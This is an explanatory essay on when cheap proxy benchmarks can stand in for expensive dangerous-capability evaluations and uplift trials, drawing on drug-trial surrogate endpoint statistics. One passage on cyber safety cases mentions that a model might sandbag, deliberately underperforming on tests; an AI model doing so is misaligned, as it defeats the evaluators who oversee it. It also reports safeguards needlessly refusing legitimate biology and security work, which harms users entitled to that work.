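# When cheap proxy evaluations can stand in for expensive dangerous-capability tests

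## Cheap and expensive tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon, by breaking into computer networks or by automating AI research. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and a few governments run their own. Many large developers have published safety policies that tie decisions to the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model's measured ability crosses a stated threshold, the developer adds safeguards, limits access or withholds the model.

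General safety tests look for problems such as toxic or untruthful answers. A dangerous-capability test also needs a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and which steps they would find hard without help. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, treats the threat model as part of the definition of a dangerous capability. The same ability can matter under one threat model and be irrelevant under another. For example, an AI model that teaches basic laboratory technique helps a novice much more than a trained virologist, who gains almost nothing from it.

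The best test of whether a model has a dangerous capability is often too slow or too expensive to run on every model. That test is the target evaluation, and a cheaper measurement used in its place is a proxy evaluation. Anyone who relies on a proxy needs to know how well it predicts the target evaluation's result.

### The range of tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts biology tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with automatic grading, and the simplest ones consist of multiple-choice questions. Three biology benchmarks turn up again and again in developers' reports:

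- WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has roughly four thousand four-option questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers everyday research skills such as reading figures, handling genetic sequences and finding errors in laboratory protocols.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers the troubleshooting of virology experiments, including know-how that researchers seldom write down.

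In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT by far the most informative of the three tests about real risk. They consider WMDP closer to a science quiz. LAB-Bench's protocol questions require the model to spot an error that the test's makers planted in a public protocol, and they point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

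Scores on these tests are not comparable. A random guess on a WMDP question has a one in four chance of being right. A VCT question presents four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones, so a random guess has at most a one in sixteen chance. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own sub-fields.

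Free-response questions remove the help that a list of options gives. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, switched to open answers and more realistic contexts, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46% depending on the model. Agent tasks go further and give the model software tools and hours of working time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers both kinds. Among 13 models with downloadable weights, Beam came first on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, tied for third on VCT, and came eighth on general molecular biology and eleventh on both of two agent tasks in biological design. The ranks are noisy, since one percentage point separated the top five on the pathogen test and each agent task had only ten targets. Even so, a reader's view of Beam would depend on which of these results they saw.

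Simulated environments are the most demanding tests that involve no human participants. In cybersecurity, the environment is a cyber range, a mock network that the model must attack from beginning to end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question the model over many turns to try to elicit harmful help. Google, for instance, had domain experts judge one model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. The method is good at proving that a capability exists, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exercise tends to stop once harmful content appears, and that red-teamers rarely check what the same person could have found with a search engine.

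That comparison is the business of an uplift trial. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone, and an uplift trial measures it by comparing people with and without access to the model, ideally after assigning them at random. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

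so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a warning flag of its own. The ratio has an awkward property. Going from 1% to 5% success and going from 20% to 100% both give U = 5, although the second puts far more capable people into the world. Ho and Berg noticed a related puzzle in Anthropic's published threshold for one of its trials: five times a baseline of 25% would be a score of 125%. The difference in percentage points is therefore worth having alongside the ratio.

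Some uplift trials take place entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Trials in a physical laboratory are rarer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public one, from the organisation Active Site. The trial put 153 people with little laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half had AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. All participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

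The results of both cheap and expensive tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 20-hour cyber range until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write). On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens took the best models from reliably completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours to completing ones that take about 14. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore only a lower bound on a model's ability, and a poor basis for concluding that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

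### What the tests cost and how long they take

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from least to most persuasive: theoretical argument, evaluations of the model on a computer, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents and near-misses. SecureBio estimates that building a benchmark for the second tier costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a third-tier trial with enough participants to detect an effect costs millions.

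Other figures make the gap look smaller, because a good benchmark can cost as much to build as a trial costs to run. In a February 2026 post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and took part in the Active Site trial, gives the trial's cost as $1.9 million. It estimates VCT's cost at $0.4 million and puts LAB-Bench's at $2.9 million, about 50% more than the trial's. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that WMDP cost over $200,000.

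Proxy evaluations save money when the next model has to be tested. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for a single run on a single model. HELM, a broad set of question-and-answer tests, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model in 2022. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, costs between $8 and $2,829, and PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. These are not biology tests, but their formats are similar, and their prices suggest that re-running a proxy costs a few thousand dollars, while a new trial costs close to two million. Agent benchmarks save less because their results vary from run to run. Running PaperBench eight times, enough to say something about reliability, would cost more than $75,000.

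How much a developer saves with a benchmark depends on how many models it can test before models beat the experts and it can no longer support a rule-out. If each run costs $1,000 and the benchmark serves 20 models, VCT costs $21,000 per model and LAB-Bench $146,000. If it serves only four, the figures are $101,000 and $726,000. METR similarly says that the annual costs of benchmarks and trials are closer than they look, since models overtake most benchmarks within months. METR adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing one more model is easy once the participants have been recruited. However, this helps only with models that exist while the participants are still in the laboratory.

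Time is the harder constraint. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The trial needed eight weeks of laboratory work and the full attention of four people for over a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Its results appeared in February 2026 and described models from the middle of 2025. By November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) had shown that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model therefore usually has only proxy results to rely on.

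### Five substitutions

Proxies are cheap for different reasons. There are five common substitutions, and each rests on an assumption that can fail separately from the others.

A tester can shorten a test by running a subset of the questions or stopping each attempt early. This assumes that the omitted part would have given similar results, which is often true for fixed question sets. Hugging Face cites work that cut the compute needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the comparable reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A safety threshold also depends on a model's score, which can change even if the ranking doesn't. Stopping early is riskier than dropping questions at random because, as AISI found, it loses the longest and hardest tasks first.

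A proxy evaluation can test a component skill instead of the complete task. WMDP does this with questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, or a component of, what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in order. Ruling out danger from a low score assumes that the component is necessary, which would be wrong for a model that knows little from memory but can search the literature. Inferring danger from a high score assumes that help with the components leads to completion of the whole task. In the Active Site trial, signs of help at individual steps did not turn into a significant rise in completed workflows.

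Nearly all benchmarks test the model alone rather than a person using it, which assumes that users get roughly the same results from the model as testers do. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without, yet the models alone often beat the novices using them. On those tasks, the model's own score would have overstated what its users could do. The score can also understate it, since a determined person can work for hours, cross-check several models and notice when an answer makes no sense. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include the model working alone as a third condition, which would measure this gap directly.

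For ethical and legal reasons, testers must use a harmless task in place of a hazardous one. They assume that the two tasks are difficult in the same places and that the model helps equally well with both. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to check this by describing tasks along shared dimensions and requiring that results on one task predict results on similar ones, with an out-of-sample R² above, say, 0.25, before anyone extends the claim to the hazardous task. That bar is low, since an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The last step, from the nearest permissible task to the hazardous one, also remains untested by design.

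Finally, a developer can test a small model in place of a large one, usually by training several small models in the same way and extending the trend. This assumes that the trend continues without a jump. SecureBio observes that benchmark scores tend to rise predictably with scale, while practical usefulness can jump once models pass some level, as happened with coding agents. Behaviour can also change with size. When Reflection AI enlarged the model from which Beam learns safe behaviour from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the data and method unchanged, that model's rate of needless refusals fell by almost half. This result concerns refusals rather than dangerous capability, but a tester who relied on the smaller model would have greatly overestimated the larger one's refusal rate.

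Most real proxies combine several of these substitutions. A developer who reads VCT as evidence about bioweapons is relying on a test that measures a component skill, runs the model alone and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI added a fourth substitution by running only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. Even the Active Site trial used harmless stand-in tasks, so the target evaluation is itself a proxy for what people are worried about, though a much better one.

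### Two fields with the same problem

Drug trials have faced this difficulty for decades. When an outcome patients care about, such as survival, takes too long to observe, researchers instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size. Medical statisticians have worked out criteria for when this replacement is justified, and there is a long record of surrogates that predicted the real outcome and others that did not.

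Engineers face this problem in simulation, where a coarse model of the air flowing over a wing may run in minutes and a detailed one in days. Multi-fidelity modelling combines many fast, less accurate (low-fidelity) results with a few slow, more accurate (high-fidelity) ones, and uses the high-fidelity results to estimate the errors in the low-fidelity ones. When the two kinds of result are closely related, this gives a better estimate of the high-fidelity result than spending the same computing time on high-fidelity runs alone.

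## Deciding what the proxy result will be used to claim

Whether VCT is a valid proxy depends on what someone wants to claim from the result. Suppose a model scores 40%, well above the expert virologists' average. It would probably do about as well on similar questions, and the score gives its developer a decent reason to run an uplift trial. The score is much weaker evidence that a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory, and it gives no reason to think the model is safe.

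Psychologists and educational testers have long held that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test by itself. Reynolds (2026) applies this view to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more general inferences have to meet stronger conditions and need more extensive evidence.

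Developers mostly use proxies to support one of four claims: that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that it is time to run the expensive test, that one model is more capable than another, or that the expensive test would give a result close to a predicted value.

### What each claim needs from the proxy

A developer can use a proxy to conclude that a model lacks a capability only if nearly every model that has the capability scores above the cut-off. False alarms matter less, because the developer can still give a high-scoring model a better test.

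A proxy used to decide when to run the expensive test must also warn early enough to leave time for it. For this, many safety policies rely on precursor evaluations, which test a component ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that the precursor ability must appear first, with a gap wide enough for testers to notice. They think developers cannot currently justify either assumption rigorously, since a single underlying improvement could produce both abilities at once.

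OpenAI's Astra model is a recent case in which the warning worked. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI expanded its testing, and less than four weeks later *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold. The early results only had to show that better tests were due. However, a developer who runs the expensive test only after a warning is treating every score below the warning level as ruling out the capability, so a proxy used this way also needs a low miss rate.

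To rank two models, a proxy only has to put them in the right order, even if its scores are far from the true values. But giving both models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a set of tools that suits one model may hold back another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from a benchmark of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for the older model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

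A ranking also provides little evidence of safety. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological capability in Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman notes, Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous. The comparison would have helped if Opus 4 had passed the expensive test, because a model weaker in the relevant skill than a cleared model is probably safe too.

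The most demanding claim is a prediction of the expensive test's result. It requires a numerical relationship between the two tests, an estimate of the error, and reason to believe that the relationship holds for the new model. It often also requires a chain of inferences, such as from a benchmark score to how much the model would help a novice, and from there to success in the laboratory. Reynolds shows that two well-supported inferences need not form a well-supported chain. One study may describe a model working alone on virology questions, and another may describe novices using an older model on different tasks. Both studies can be sound even if the second doesn't start from what the first found. In Reynolds's real example, which comes from law, vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in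 more than 17% of queries.

### The rule-out argument

Release decisions lean most heavily on rule-outs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the reasoning as an inability argument: the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. OpenAI used one in July 2026 when it placed its GPT-5.6 models below Critical, on the ground that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The argument runs as follows:

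1. A model can contribute to the harm only if it has a certain skill.
2. The testers' elicitation was good enough that a model with the skill would have scored above the cut-off.
3. This model scored below the cut-off.
4. Therefore it lacks the skill and cannot contribute to the harm.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, but any of the three can be false.

The tested skill may not be necessary, because there may be another route to the harm. For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify assuming the skill is necessary if they understood the possible routes as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify that assumption for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by means that no human would use. A model that fails the test could also still help someone who already has the skill with the rest of the task. Developers seldom defend the assumption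 in public. Stein-Perlman quotes an exception, Anthropic's statement that consistent success on one set of hacking exercises is "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations".

A low score may be the result of weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cyber benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded at 5% of one class of tasks. After another team built better software around the same model, it succeeded at 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Stein-Perlman reports that Meta had ruled out danger based on cyber tests with a similar jump, from 5% to 100%. Meta was correct that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but the low scores were not good evidence for that conclusion.

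Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no test, however thorough, can set an upper limit on what a model can do. They soften this claim for misuse, where testers only have to be better at eliciting the model's abilities than the attackers they are worried about. Testers have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Outperforming attackers seems achievable when they are amateurs, but it is much harder against a well-funded state, or once anyone can download the model.

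Finally, the score may not be low, or no one may have defined "low". OpenAI judged that its o3 model was still short of the threshold for helping novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman found that o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests and was close to the ceiling on the fourth, where a test can no longer be used to rule out a capability. OpenAI did not explain why these scores were compatible with its conclusion.

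A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a necessary skill may not be sufficient. On a multiple-choice test, the score may not even show the skill. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) contrasts naming the capital of Laos with picking it from a list of four cities. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on a public cyber benchmark, and OpenAI was concerned enough about this to build another version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI also had experts test Astra against hardened software before concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

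### A worked example from cybersecurity

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through a complete inability argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used them since 1965. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down until tests can support each part:

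- **From the objective to risk models.** The developer lists plausible combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with $1,000 and several weeks to attack critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.
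- **From risk models to proxy tasks.** The developer chooses two sets of hacking exercises, one on finding weaknesses and the other on exploiting them. The cut-offs should come from experiments that measure how well people at each level do unaided.
- **From proxy tasks to evaluation.** The developer runs the exercises, shows that the model stays below the cut-offs, and gives evidence that the elicitation was adequate.

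Each step also depends on side-claims, such as the claim that the list of risk models is good enough. Goemans and colleagues assume two important ones without evidence: that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that it has identified all the key sources of weak elicitation. They also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A state might have better private data for fine-tuning than the testers do. The model might also sandbag (deliberately underperform). They considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024 and suggested fine-tuning as a check, though fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a hidden ability.

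The template saves effort by testing the easiest attacks first and assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This only works if AI models and people find the same things difficult, and often they don't.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise other problems. The template uses evidence about monitoring and emergency plans to support the claim that novel kinds of attack pose no risk, but includes no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Their broader complaint is that AI safety cases mostly infer safety from a failure to find problems at release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case for it. This complaint seems right, but it is more a reason to demand further evidence than to drop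 the template, which at least shows where evidence is missing.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers give each claim a probability instead. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and a developer is 95% confident in each, the developer should be only 77% confident that all five hold. Some developers now express doubt in words. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell below its higher threshold for helping create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

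Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts, and they want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate. They say developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would halt much frontier development immediately. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how large one thinks the risks are. Stein-Perlman asks only that companies explain how they interpret their results and what results would change their minds. This would take little effort, and there seems to be no good reason to refuse, except where the details would help an attacker.

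### How much a negative result is worth

Even a good proxy leaves some chance that the capability is present, and the size of that chance depends on how likely the capability was beforehand. Two properties of the proxy matter. Its sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that set off a warning, and its specificity is the share of models without the capability that do not. If the prior probability is p, the probability that remains after a negative result is

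p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

If a proxy has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the prior probability that a model has the dangerous capability is 10%, a negative result lowers that probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4%. If the prior is 50%, the same result lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. A negative result is therefore less reassuring for a model that testers already suspected, because the remaining probability is about eight times higher.

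Suppose an expensive test costs $2 million, roughly the price of the Active Site trial, and that it is always right and would avert the whole loss. The loss is the expected harm from releasing a model with the capability and no extra safeguards, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster counts as $100 million. The test is worth running if the probability that the model has the capability, given the proxy result, times the loss is more than $2 million.

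| Prior | Sensitivity | Probability after a negative result | Loss above which the $2M test pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% | $146M |
| 50% | 0.9 | 11% | $18M |
| 10% | 0.5 | 6.5% | $31M |
| 50% | 0.5 | 38% | $5M |

As the last two rows show, the calculation's most serious weakness is that sensitivity is rarely known. To estimate it, testers need many models that definitely have the dangerous capability, and few exist. Even a proxy that flagged five out of five such models could have a sensitivity as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Weak elicitation lowers sensitivity further, perhaps most for new models that testers have not yet learned to use well.

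The calculation also leaves out that a real trial can be wrong, that its results may come too late, that safeguards may avert only part of the loss, and that capability comes in degrees. Nor can a developer multiply the evidence from several proxies as if the proxies were independent, because weak elicitation could make them all miss the same capability.

A developer can also apply safeguards without running the expensive test, but safeguards cost money too. If effective safeguards cost S, testing first has an expected cost of $2 million plus S times the probability that the capability is present. This is cheaper than applying safeguards immediately only if S exceeds $2 million divided by the probability that the capability is absent. With a 50% prior, a warning from the proxy raises the probability of the capability to 82%, so S would have to exceed about $11 million. If safeguards cost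 less than that, it makes sense to skip the test and apply them.

### The costs of misses and false alarms

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The usual justification for such caution is that missing a dangerous capability could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm wastes time and money. A false alarm is also easier to correct, since a developer can relax safeguards later but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

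If a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm, a proxy's result makes no difference to the decision about safeguards. With a 10% prior, the odds that the capability is present after a negative result are 1 to 72, so if a miss is more than 72 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards anyway. With a 50% prior, the threshold is only 8 times. Someone who believes that misses are thousands of times worse therefore needs a far better proxy or should not rely on one.

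False alarms still do harm, though, most obviously by causing delays. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections. Some of that delay followed a separate security incident, and the warning about Astra turned out to be correct, but a false alarm could have caused a similar delay with no benefit.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. An update later cut the number of biology-related requests that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. In cybersecurity, safeguards can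 block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026, it first tried to analyse its logs with commercial frontier models, but The Stack reports that their guardrails hindered the work. A false alarm from an evaluation would burden users in similar ways, although the needless refusals in these cases came from safeguards on models with real capabilities.

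People may also stop heeding warnings. With a 10% prior, two thirds of the example proxy's warnings would be false, and a company or government that had acted on several false warnings might reasonably start to discount the next one. The evidence that this is happening in AI is indirect. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. His complaint was about guardrails, but evaluations that repeatedly led to unnecessary guardrails would provoke the same response.

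How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what it does after a warning. Suppose two out of three warnings are false. If the developer runs a $2 million trial after each warning, it spends $4 million on false alarms for every real danger it finds, and the trials also cause delay. The same error rate is much harder to defend if the developer responds by blocking most biology requests.

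## The criteria a surrogate endpoint must meet in drug approval

Between 2010 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, according to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Statisticians have debated since the 1980s what evidence justifies using a surrogate. Correlation with the outcome patients care about turned out to be a weak defence, though it is the most common one.

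In the formulas below, Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a trial measures a blood marker and also follows patients until they recover or fail to recover.

| Group | Patients with a good marker | Recovery with a good marker | Recovery without one | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
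| Treated | 80% | 45% | 20% | 40% |

The marker predicts recovery in both groups and the treatment improves the marker, yet treated patients do worse. If recovery rates at each marker level had matched the control group's, the better markers would have raised overall recovery to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 6 percentage points through the marker and lowers it by 16 points by some other route, perhaps toxicity. A trial that measured only the marker would not detect this harm.

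A drug can improve a surrogate that predicts an outcome and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, but the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) describes three drugs that suppressed the extra beats and markedly increased mortality.

A stronger correlation would not have helped, because the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated (*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, 2016). For example, survival in months might equal the marker reading for untreated patients and the reading minus ten for treated patients. The correlation within each group is then exactly 1, but if the treatment raises the marker by five, it shortens survival by five months.

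*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Patients with better markers have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the marker in the good direction, or at least never in the bad one.
- Among patients with the same marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The example breaks only the last condition, since 45% is less than 60% and 20% is less than 40%. This is also the condition that nobody can check for a new drug without observing the true endpoint, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. The methods that follow are meant to get round this problem by using data from earlier trials.

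### Prentice's definition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what a test on it can establish. A test of whether the treatment affects S must also be a valid test of whether it affects T:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Here f(S) is the distribution of the surrogate among all patients, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within each treatment group. The left side means that the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, and the right side means that it has no effect on the true endpoint.

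Checking this directly would take a large number of trials. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the operational criteria that statisticians use instead:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
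4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

A surrogate's validity depends mostly on the last criterion, which one might call the capture condition. If a treatment can affect survival only through the surrogate, then a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change survival. The drug in the example fails this condition because patients with a good marker have a 60% chance of recovery without the drug and a 45% chance with it.

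Whether the capture condition holds depends on the treatment, so a marker is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He saw little prospect of a universal surrogate for any outcome.

Breast cancer screening shows how hard it is to choose a good surrogate even for one intervention. Researchers wanted to judge screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but strict enough that women with one are equally likely to die whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

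Prentice's criteria also have statistical problems. The capture condition requires the effect of treatment that remains after adjusting for the surrogate to be zero, which a trial cannot prove. In a small trial, this remaining effect will usually be statistically insignificant whether or not the surrogate is good. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the condition can reject a poor surrogate but cannot validate a good one. The criteria also require a significant effect on the true endpoint, but researchers who have already shown one don't need a surrogate for that drug. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

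### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, replaced the yes-or-no question with an estimate of how much of the treatment effect passes through the surrogate. Let β be the effect of treatment on the true endpoint, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

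PE = 1 − β_S / β.

If the surrogate captures the treatment's entire effect, β_S is zero and PE is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug, researchers followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced heart disease, and its estimated effect was −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for cholesterol levels one year into the trial cut the estimate to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half the effect. But the 95% confidence interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which is consistent with cholesterol explaining almost none of the effect or all of it.

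The interval is wide because PE divides one uncertain number by another. When β is not much larger than its standard error, small chance variations in β change the ratio a lot. Freedman and colleagues calculated that even if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, a trial whose treatment effect was twice its standard error would have at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least half. The chance rises to 92% if the effect is four times its standard error, but few trials produce effects that clear.

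Another flaw of PE is that it isn't a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 1. In the example at the start of this section, the treatment lowers recovery by 10 points overall and by 15 to 20 points after adjustment for the marker, so PE is between −0.5 and −1. In data on ovarian cancer, the estimate was 1.34.

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed splitting PE into two simpler quantities. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the strength of the link between surrogate and true endpoint among patients who received the same treatment. In a trial of 190 patients who were losing their sight, the adjusted association was strong. Patients with early vision loss had about 19 times the odds of severe loss at one year. The relative effect was close to 1, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20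 to 3.15. A single trial can provide good evidence that a marker predicts patients' outcomes but almost none about whether a drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on those outcomes.

### Evidence from many trials

The natural remedy is to treat each trial as one data point. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, did this in two stages. They first estimate the treatment's effects separately in each trial. For patient j in trial i,

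S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

where α_i is the treatment effect on the surrogate, β_i is the effect on the true endpoint, the μ terms are the averages without treatment, and the ε terms are differences between individual patients. They then examine how β_i varies with α_i across trials. This gives two measures of association, both between 0 and 1.

The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T. It describes whether, among patients on the same treatment in the same trial, those with better surrogates also have better outcomes:

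R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT),

where σ_SS and σ_TT are the variances of the two error terms and σ_ST is their covariance.

The trial-level R² describes whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint. In its simpler form, it is

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb),

where d_aa and d_bb are the variances of α_i and β_i across trials and d_ab is their covariance. The trial-level measure is the one a regulator needs for a new drug, because the regulator will see α for that drug and has to predict β.

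Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. Four data points are too few, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre and obtained 50 units. Time until the cancer progressed did well as a surrogate for survival, with an R²_trial of about 0.94 and an R²_indiv of about 0.89. For the eye disease, they rejected vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year, where the values were much lower, at 0.69 and 0.48.

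All four ovarian cancer trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the 50 units showed that the relationship held across hospitals and groups of patients, but could not show that it would hold for a drug that works differently. Buyse and colleagues themselves argue that variety among trials, including in treatments, makes a stable relationship convincing.

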